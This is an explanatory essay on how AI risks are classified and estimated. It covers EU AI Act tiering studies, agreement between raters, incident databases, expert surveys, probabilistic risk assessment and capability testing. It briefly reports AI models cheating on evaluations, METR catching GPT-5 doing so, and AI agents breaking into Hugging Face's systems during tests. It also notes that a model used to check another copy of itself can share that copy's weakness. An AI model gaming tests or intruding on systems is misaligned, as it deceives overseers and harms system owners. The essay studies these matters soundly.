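In March 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* rated 18% of a sample of corporate AI systems high-risk and 42% low-risk, and left the other 40% unclear. The sample had 106 systems, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). Depending on how the unclear cases turned out, the high-risk share could have been from 18% to 58%.

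That 40% is now mainly of historical interest because it rests on draft texts and leaves out the exemption in Article 6(3). The appliedAI Institute also acknowledges that missing information about some systems contributed to the unclear ratings. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the institute's later study of 628 German AI start-ups under the final Act, could not conclusively classify 69 of them (11%) and rated about a quarter of the rest high-risk.

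The fall from 40% to 11% may reflect differences between the studies rather than a clearer law. The later study covered start-ups instead of mostly industrial systems, and its method combined legal expertise, a language model and manual checks. Neither figure measures agreement between assessors. A second team might have found different systems unclear, or confidently put some of the "clear" ones in another tier.

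### Rating how bad the harm could be

Researchers have also tested whether assessors agree on severity. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then worked alone. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, with a written description of every level. The table shows five of the eight qualities.

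| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

By the usual convention, a single psychiatrist's ratings had poor reliability on all eight qualities. Less than a fifth of the variation in severity ratings came from real differences between the answers. Agreement on severity was almost exactly what chance would produce (Krippendorff's alpha = −0.001).

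Averaging several ratings helps, because individual leanings partly cancel out. If r is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the average of k raters is:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For severity, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 3 × 0.186 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.186) = 0.41. Reaching 0.75 would take 14 psychiatrists, assuming the additional raters disagreed in the same way as the first three. Few organisations could afford to have 14 psychiatrists rate every answer.

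The psychiatrists also barely distinguished severity from likelihood. Their scores for the two had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts relied on one overall impression of risk. If so, combining the two scores in a risk matrix would count that impression twice.

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, but their figures are less clear-cut. Ratings differed from their average by 0.60 points both for answers that might support suicidal thoughts and for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The figure was 0.57 for self-harm and lowest, at 0.46, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. It is safer to conclude that experts agree no better about suicide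 and self-harm than about other topics.

Interviews with the three psychiatrists suggested why their ratings differed. One first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was lenient if it couldn't. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold answer counted as a failure. The third stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot doesn't have access to, and was the strictest overall.

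The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly on boundaries, meaning how well an answer made the chatbot's limits plain. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 because they didn't remind the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them. The most lenient one was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The strictest psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the most lenient one gave a 4.

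Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists were applying different but legitimate clinical philosophies, so more training or discussion would not resolve their disagreement. If so, averaging their scores would produce a compromise that represents none of their views. The consistent gaps between raters support this view, since careless mistakes would make a rater score sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the others.

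The argument is weaker as a reason to give up on common ratings. The dispute over boundaries is about whether a chatbot must say explicitly that it is an AI. A regulator could decide that and write the rule into the scale, and all three psychiatrists could then apply it, even if one thought it was wrong. They would still disagree, but about one public decision that people could challenge instead of across hundreds of separate ratings. A rule like this is harder to write for severity, because severity depends on who reads the answer and what they do next.

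Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't represent their profession, and a different three might have agreed more or less. Each rated every answer only once, so nobody knows how closely they would have matched their own scores on a second rating. Some of the apparent difference in philosophy could be inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own scoring. Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that such disagreement can happen, and call for other panels to repeat the test.

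Psychiatry developed its standard diagnostic manual partly because clinicians who diagnosed the same patients agreed poorly. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the manual's fifth edition in which agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 on kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, depending on the diagnosis. Those clinicians were assessing real patients, using definitions that had been worked on for decades. Even with long practice, assessors can evidently agree well on some judgements and poorly on others, so a single reliability figure for a whole scheme would hide those differences.

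### Better definitions and AI raters

The simplest help is a clear definition with examples. In the company study by Schnitzer and colleagues, the 67 unobserved users opened definitions and examples more often than any other kind of help. Only six opened an expert's contact details, although users rated having an expert to contact very highly. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* contain many practical examples, but nobody can tell from the examples alone how much they improve agreement.

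Assessors can also test their instructions on each other. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), four raters sorted 87 of the AI Act's requirements by whether they dealt with a risk, a process or paperwork. They first tried their instructions on 21 requirements, discussed the differences, rewrote the instructions and tried again until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.61. The method takes few resources, but all four raters had backgrounds in AI engineering or research, and lawyers or patients' groups might have read the final instructions differently.

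In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026), of the technology company Cisco, studied content moderation, which here meant deciding whether a conversation contains harassment, hate speech or non-violent crime. They replaced one-paragraph definitions with long documents full of rulings on difficult cases, including more than 300 lines for harassment. Three people and three language models from different companies then applied these documents to the same 392 conversations.

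| Category | Conversations per 1,000 without a unanimous label, people | The same, language models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

The models agreed with each other more often than the people did in every category, and the gap was by far the largest in the broadest one. Berlin and Swanda checked the cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and found two common human errors. People put conversations in a neighbouring category without checking whether each definition applied. They also reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the rules.

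Longer definitions also made the models more consistent with each other. On a separate set of everyday conversations, two models disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 cases per 1,000 when they used the one-paragraph definition and in 0.4 per 1,000 when they used the long document.

However, these rates are not corrected for chance agreement. The long documents exclude a lot, such as fiction with no real target, and as few as 16 conversations counted as harassment under the long definition. Raters have fewer chances to disagree when almost everything is rated harmless, so some of the improvement may come from a narrower category rather than better judgement.

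The models also disagreed when two rules in a document conflicted. For example, one rule might cover slurs while another excluded educational material, and each model would cite a different rule. Adding detail can't prevent this unless someone also decides which rule takes priority. Lawyers face the same problem with the exemption in Article 6(3), where careful readers reach different conclusions.

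### Software that assigns the tier

Language models can also sort whole systems into the AI Act's risk tiers. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) built a test of 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each labelled with a tier. They then tried a program that looks up relevant articles of the Act and uses a medium-sized language model to choose the tier.

Their results use three measures. Precision is the share of systems the program put in a tier that belonged there. Recall is the share of the systems belonging in a tier that the program found. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are:

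F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Tier | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0.87 | 86% | 89% |
| High-risk | 0.85 | 82% | 88% |
| Limited | 0.65 | 51% | 88% |
| Minimal | 0.45 | 97% | 29% |

The program found 88% of the high-risk systems. It did worst on minimal-risk systems, putting 71% of them in a higher tier. Those errors would cost companies money but leave nobody unprotected. The 12% of high-risk systems it missed matter more, because any placed in a lower tier would lose their safeguards. A more capable model might well do better.

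A language model also wrote the descriptions and their labels. It started from a tier and invented systems to fit it, so the descriptions are probably more typical of their tiers than real products are. An F1 of 0.85 therefore measures how well one model's answers match another's, and is little evidence of how accurately either would classify the imaging tool.

Some of the labels may be legally wrong. Davvetas and colleagues based the limited-risk tier partly on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems. A program that applied the Act correctly could therefore be marked wrong.

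TERE4AI, the software that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested, uses a language model to propose facts about a system and quote the documentation for each one. A person can correct these facts before a fixed script applies the Act's rules to them. The same facts therefore always lead to the same tier, and a critic can point to the fact or rule that seems wrong.

The script doesn't remove disagreement. A majority of the experts accepted every fact the software proposed, but the experts still disagreed about the imaging tool. The software left at least 38 of its 44 standard facts blank for each system because it found no value for them in the documentation.

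### Agreement without accuracy

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also had a language model grade the 37 drafted requirements. For each one, the model agreed with the majority of experts that it was correct, but a program that automatically approved every requirement would have agreed just as often.

People can share an error too. In Hanif's experiment, most participants who worked from the text alone thought the Act banned software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. The reference answer, taken from the literature, was that such software is high-risk. If that answer is right, a majority vote would have put the software in the wrong tier, and adding participants with the same misunderstanding would have made the result look more certain.

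Agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions. When the participants with a legal background switched to the decision tree, their alpha on the obvious cases fell from 0.51 to 0.43, while their correct answers rose from 10 to 11 out of 14. One more correct answer is far too little to show that the tree helped them, but if only agreement had been reported, the tree would have seemed harmful.

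Experts may all agree on a rating and read the law correctly, yet learn little about risk. All five experts put the CV-ranking system in the high-risk tier. But the Act's list doesn't include error rates, so that rating would be correct whether the system wrongly rejected 20 people a year or 2,000. Someone would have to count the wrongful rejections separately.

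## How can the likelihood of harm be estimated?

An employer could estimate how often the CV-ranking tool wrongly rejects people by having recruiters recheck a random sample of the rejected applications. Few AI systems are checked this way, so assessors usually have to rely on reports of past incidents, expert judgement, or a model that breaks a harm into steps and estimates the likelihood of each.

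### Why incident counts mislead

Public databases collect AI incidents mainly from the news. By mid-2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The monthly counts are rising, which looks like evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why it may not be. A count combines how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how much of the harm gets reported:

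Recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share reported

Suppose that in one year the use of a chatbot triples, better design halves the harm per use, and growing press interest doubles the share of incidents that journalists report:

3 × 1/2 × 2 = 3

The count triples, although each conversation is half as dangerous as before.

Usually, only a small share of incidents is reported. Before an incident enters a database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record and report it. The report then has to reach the database and fit its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining incidents got through each of these six stages, 1 in 64 would enter the database.

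Some harms are far more likely to be recorded than others. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car will probably be in the news the same day, and a regulator will investigate it. A person whom the CV tool wrongly rejects may never learn that software made the decision, let alone that a disability was the reason. The tool could wrongly reject 2,000 people a year without appearing in any database, so a clean record is much better evidence of safety for the car than for the CV tool.

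### Comparing two periods

Mengesha and colleagues borrow their method from epidemiologists, who also have to work with patchy reports from populations of unknown size. An analyst starts with a question that states who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. For the CV tool, the question might be "Of the applicants with a disability whose CVs the tool ranks, how many does it wrongly reject each calendar year?"

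The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the crash reports that car makers file. Without one, the analyst combines several partial sources, or asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains.

Letting analysts abstain matters because people can easily mistake a missing number for a low one, as can happen with Canada's questionnaire. When an analyst abstains, others can see that the estimate is missing and try to supply it.

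If both trends are clear enough, they place the harm in one of four categories:

| | Harm per use is rising | Harm per use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure is rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure is falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

The categories describe only the direction in which a harm is changing. A harm can be "mitigating" while the number of victims grows, if exposure rises faster than the harm per use falls.

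### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues apply the method to conversations in which people in the United States turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate how many of these conversations involve the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them, and compare 2024 with 2025.

A language model first searched the AI Incident Database and estimated how many cases each matching entry described. It found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, for a total of two cases. For 2025, it found 12 entries and estimated that they described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total.

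Six of the 12 entries described individual cases, three reported safety tests in which testers had drawn out harmful answers, and three described a general pattern instead of an event. Two of the entries about general patterns accounted for almost the whole count. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The other covered an assessment, across several platforms, of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. The count therefore rose at least 5,000-fold mainly because two organisations published large numbers, which is not evidence that chatbots were behaving worse.

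The OECD's monitor had a different fault. Many of its matching entries, 8 for 2024 and 77 for 2025, were duplicates or general stories. Removing those left one suicide for 2024 and three cases, with a total count of four, for 2025. Duplicates arise partly because the monitor only groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can appear as a new incident.

Mengesha and colleagues used the databases only to set a minimum. They built their main estimate from data on how people use chatbots:

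1. **Users.** They combined ChatGPT's weekly user numbers with its share of web traffic to AI chatbots and the share of its users who live in the United States, about 18%. This gave about 34 million weekly chatbot users in the country in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. **Exposure.** OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots in both years, this gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
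3. **Harm.** From OpenAI's published test results, they estimated that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applied to all chatbots, this gives about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The likelihood of a bad response in one of these conversations therefore fell by almost half:

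2024: 2.4 million ÷ 4 million = 60%

2025: 4 million ÷ 12 million = 33%

Exposure tripled while the number of bad responses grew by a factor of about 1.7, so the harm counts as "mitigating". Mengesha and colleagues conclude that chatbots became safer per use even though total harm grew.

They hold this conclusion with medium confidence. They treated each harm estimate as uncertain by a factor of two, which puts the 2025 total between 2 million and 8 million, and each exposure estimate as uncertain by a factor of 1.5. In random draws from these ranges, the result was "mitigating" 58.6% of the time and "escalating" 9.8% of the time. In the other 31.6%, the trends were too unclear to classify. These percentages are less exact than they look because the factors of two and 1.5 are rough judgements.

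The fall from 60% to 33% also comes entirely from OpenAI's own tests. The company ran them on "challenging" conversations, so the true rate in ordinary ones is probably lower in both years. This affects both years in much the same way, so it does little to distort the comparison. A more serious problem would be if other companies' chatbots had improved less than OpenAI's. Mengesha and colleagues single out platforms, popular with teenagers, where users talk to invented characters that tend to agree with whatever the user says.

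Yearly totals hide something else. The same inputs can give the number of bad responses in a single week:

January 2024: 34 million × 0.15% × 60% ≈ 31,000

December 2025: 243 million × 0.15% × 8% ≈ 29,000

The weekly number peaked in the middle of 2025 and was back to where it had started by the end of the year. An analyst may find that total harm rose or stayed level, depending on whether they compare years or weeks. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

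The estimate also doesn't measure how many people were hurt. A bad response is a hazardous event in the product-safety sense, and most of the 4 million were probably not followed by an injury. Counting those that were would require surveys and health records, because people seldom report such private conversations.

Incident data are weakest for deliberate harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, and had to leave both unclassified. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts usually go unreported, so analysts know neither the exposure nor the success rate. Cyberattacks are also among the harms that AI developers try to prevent through their safety policies, and this lack of data is one reason estimates for those harms rely so heavily on expert opinion.

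### What 272 experts expected

The largest recent collection of such opinions is a survey that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. An expert who misread a question can correct the answer, and nobody has to defer to a famous colleague. The survey ran in September, October and November 2025, with one round each month. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

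Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over the next five years in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

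Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The table shows four of the risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
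| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The intervals are narrower than the range of the experts' own estimates because they show only how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. Individual experts differed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record.

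The drop in the last column is hard to interpret too. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in one sentence to avoid influencing the answers, so one expert may have imagined voluntary guidelines and another strict licensing. The risks with the highest starting figures could also fall the furthest.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The top level of the survey's severity scale, "catastrophic", includes outcomes as different as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and the global collapse of democracy. In its press release, the University of Queensland (2026) described the finding as at least a 10% chance of one of these outcomes, listing the million deaths first. A reader could easily take this to mean a 10% chance of a million deaths, which the survey can't support.

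Suppose one expert thinks there is a 10% chance that AI-assisted fraud will cost $100 billion and almost no chance that it will kill a million people. Another thinks there is a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic. Both put 10 of their 100 points on "catastrophic", and the average doesn't show which outcome either had in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to quantify.

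A financial catastrophe might not even be a single event. One participant thought that pragmatic mitigations would struggle to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, counting biased decisions about jobs, insurance and loans. Over five years:

5 × $20 billion = $100 billion

On this reading, the combined harm from enough tools like the CV ranker could count as a catastrophe, even if no single tool caused a disaster. That may be a reasonable way to count, but such a catastrophe is very different from a pandemic, and a government would prepare for it differently.

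Another participant objected that the survey didn't make clear what to compare the harm with. The example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, so they are less likely to get a transplant, and some die waiting. The formula's harm might be all of those deaths, or only the extra deaths compared with what doctors would otherwise have done. If the alternative was an expensive blood test that many patients' insurance wouldn't cover, there might be few extra deaths.

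Vasco Grilo raised a similar doubt after *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) presented the results on an online forum. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause of these harms instead of only AI. If they would barely change, experts might be blaming AI for disasters that were likely anyway, because AI is now part of almost everything. The survey can't rule this out because its two scenarios differ in how people manage AI, and neither describes a world without it. The objection is stronger for inequality or false information, which existed long before AI, than for misaligned AI systems.

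### How far to trust the numbers

Saeri and colleagues anticipated several other criticisms. Their participants are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers. Earlier research found that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as much more likely than proven forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they were asked about 800 million deaths, while Saeri's participants were asked about one million.

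Saeri and colleagues point out that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because a 10% chance and a 1% chance also differ by a factor of ten. The forecast they cite also concerns a different event, in which AI causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

The 24 probabilities can't simply be combined. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

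1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

If all 18 risks would come about through the same chain of events, their combined probability would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one, because the risks are probably related. For instance, a cyberattack made possible by a model's dangerous capabilities could count under two of the headings.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, goes further than these cautions allow. It compares the results with established risk frameworks, most of which would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. In the paper itself, Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as a summary of expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and note that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold. Slattery,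 a co-author, was also more cautious in an interview with Burnham for *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, describing the risks as ones that experts consider worth attention now.

The survey is good evidence that specialists in AI risk don't regard catastrophe as remote, but much weaker evidence that the chance is 20% rather than 2%. Anyone applying a tier with a numerical threshold would need to know which figure is closer.

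### Building a probability from steps

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem, since they needed to know the chance of a meltdown before one had happened. They used probabilistic risk assessment, which first became prominent in the Apollo space programme. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes how nuclear engineers use this method to trace each sequence of failures that could damage a reactor's core and calculate its probability.

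In a simplified reactor with invented numbers, the main cooling pump fails once every 10 years, the backup fails to start 1 time in 100, and the operators fail to restore cooling in time on 1 occasion in 10:

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 a year

Engineers can estimate the probability of an event they have never seen from more common events, such as pump failures, which happen often enough for their rates to be known. This means engineers don't have to wait 10,000 years to check the estimate.

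The multiplication goes wrong if one cause can defeat several safeguards. Suppose 1 in 10 pump failures is due to a flood, which always disables the backup as well. The backup then fails in about 11% of cases instead of 1%:

1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 1/100 = 0.109

The chance of core damage is now almost 11 times as high, although every pump is as reliable as before. AI safeguards can share a weakness in the same way. If a company uses copies of one language model to answer questions and to check the answers, a prompt that makes the first copy give a harmful answer may well make the second approve it.

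Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method to AI. Assessors look for hazards by systematically reviewing a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then estimate a likelihood and a severity for each path, write down the evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* sets out such paths for six risks, including cyberattacks and a gradual loss of control over AI.

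The likelihood of harm from an AI model is much harder to estimate than the likelihood of failure in a pump or power grid. Engineers can measure how often each component of a power grid fails, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates. Developers also update models frequently, and a model may fail in a way that no one had listed. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend estimating both likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering a factor of ten.

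How wide the uncertainty can become is clear from the earlier calculation for biological weapons, whose invented figures gave one attack every 50 years. Suppose that three of those figures could each be up to three times too high or too low: the number of people who try to misuse the model, the share who get past its filters, and the share of those who make a weapon only because of its help. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined uncertainty is a factor of:

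3^√3 ≈ 6.7

The estimate then ranges from one attack every 7.5 years to one every 335 years. If all three errors go in the same direction, the range widens to between one every 2 years and one every 1,350 years.

Even so, a company can use the calculation to see where better evidence would help. If it tested its filters so thoroughly that it knew exactly how many people get past them, the uncertainty would shrink to a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7. That still leaves a range from one attack every 11 years to one every 236 years. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from how many people would try and how much the model helps them. Capability evaluations can provide evidence about how much the model helps, but only police and intelligence agencies are likely to know much about how many people would try.

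Such a model also leaves out any path its builders didn't think of. For example, a calculation that begins with malicious customers would have missed the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own tests. The total therefore covers only the risk from the listed paths, and Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample margin for unforeseen ones.

### Events that have never happened

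When nobody has seen an event, it is tempting to put its probability at zero. Statisticians have a simple way to show how much a clean record proves. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

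For large n, the solution is close to:

p = 3 ÷ n

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, of 3 divided by the number of trials. Suppose a shop that sells cleaning products asks its chatbot 3,000 test questions about mixing them and gets no dangerous answers. The upper limit is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If customers ask 10,000 such questions a month, the chatbot could still give 10 dangerous answers in that time. To lower the limit to one in a million, the shop would need to test 3 million questions without a failure.

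The result is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. It holds only if the trials resemble real use. Three thousand versions of one question are closer to a single trial than to 3,000, and polite questions are weak evidence of how a system responds to someone deliberately trying to get a harmful answer.

For catastrophes, the rule gives almost no reassurance. In the four years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, no one has used AI to kill a million people. With so few trials the shortcut is inaccurate, but the full formula gives:

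1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 53%

Four years without an incident can't rule out even a 53% chance of one per year. Nobody believes the chance is that high, but that belief rests on other evidence, such as how hard biological weapons are to make. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, and ruling that out would take about 142 years without an incident. By then the record would be about obsolete systems, since the models of 2026 can already do far more than those of 2022.

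For the same reason, the experts' forecasts will be hard to check when their five years end in September 2030. Suppose a regulator considers two figures equally plausible for one of the risks, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance. Five years without a catastrophe are 90% likely if the first figure is right and 99% likely if the second is. The regulator's confidence in the 10% figure should then fall from 50% to:

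0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) = 48%

Evidence about the separate steps can change an estimate much faster. If a few weeks of testing showed that novices with a model's help did no better in the laboratory than novices without it, the regulator would have good reason to lower the estimate for biological weapons well before 2030.

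## Do tests of AI models measure the harm they could do?

Laboratory trials with novices are slow and expensive, so most ratings of advanced models start from something cheaper. The developer gives the model a set of tasks and scores the results. The scores usually lead to a tier in four steps:

1. The developer starts from a threshold, such as serious help for novices who want to make a biological weapon.
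2. It works out which skills a model would need to give that help, and collects tasks that require them.
3. It runs the model on the tasks and compares the score with a cut-off, such as the score of human specialists.
4. If the model falls well short, the developer concludes that it lacks the ability and leaves it in the lower tier. Otherwise the developer investigates further, or applies the higher tier's safeguards as a precaution.

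These tests are better at ruling danger out than at proving it. A model that can't find the mistake in a simple written experiment is unlikely to guide a novice through a difficult one, but a model that can find it may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. Several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices, according to Bengio and colleagues, but none of those companies had shown that a novice could succeed.

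How much a reassuring result is worth depends on how often the test would detect the ability if the model had it. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to have a dangerous ability or to lack it. The test detects the ability 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.95) = 9.5%

If the test would detect the ability only half the time, the chance is:

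0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.95) = 34%

The developer would publish the same sentence in both cases, that testing found no sign of the ability.

### Better tools and more attempts

A test can miss an ability because the testers used the model badly. A language model on its own only produces text. Developers add scaffolding, software that lets the model search the web, run code, divide up a long job and check its own work.

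Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trade association techUK summarises the findings in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI found that scaffolding remains a key factor in what the best systems can do. It also found that agents with tools such as search or code execution are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. A test in which the model answers biology questions from memory would miss some of that ability.

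More computing time also raises scores. Bengio and colleagues describe large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science when a model can generate intermediate steps before it answers. Simply trying again can help as well. Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer in 5% of attempts. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

Retrying works well in hacking, because a failed attempt takes little effort and the attacker knows at once when one has worked. It works much less well in a laboratory, where each attempt takes materials and weeks of effort. The same 5% success rate could therefore mean a serious ability in one field and a negligible one in another.

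A test score is normally a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails a task might still be able to do it under a different set-up. Cheating is the exception, because a model that passes by finding the answer key hasn't shown the skill. Bengio and colleagues say that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. METR's *June-August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes many cases of cheating that METR caught when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.

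Testers can narrow the gap by working as hard as a determined attacker would. They can give the model good tools, allow it many attempts and set the cut-off well below the level that worries them, to leave room for later improvements. This works best for a model that stays on the developer's computers, because the developer can test it again before adding a new tool. Once anyone can download a model, other people can keep improving the set-up, and the developer can't take it back.

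### Tests that have become too easy

A test also stops being useful when the best models solve nearly all of it. If two models both score 98%, the test can't show which is more capable, and it can no longer rule out that they could do tasks harder than its hardest one.

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026).

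By March 2026, few of those tasks were still hard enough to be useful for testing the most capable models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set contained few very long tasks, and METR had guessed how long many of those would take a human instead of measuring it. If a policy had set a threshold at 24 hours, the interval would have included values in both tiers.

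METR then built longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested, so those people's performance was no longer an upper limit on the models' performance.

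Models did worse at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests that use such tasks will stay useful for longer, but someone has to judge the answers, and assessors disagree, as the psychiatrists did over chatbot answers. Kinniment and colleagues say models are improving at these tasks too.

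Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of having two people attempt each of 50 new tasks that take 32 hours:

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

At specialists' rates, that would cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times as long in a year. The same number of attempts at tasks ten times as long would take 32,000 hours.

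The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger called ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 20 hours could be as low as about 9 or as high as about 46. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, that could still change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

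A steady trend is useful for a threshold that a trend can cross, like Anthropic's for automated research, but much less useful for one that depends on whether a particular model can do a particular thing.

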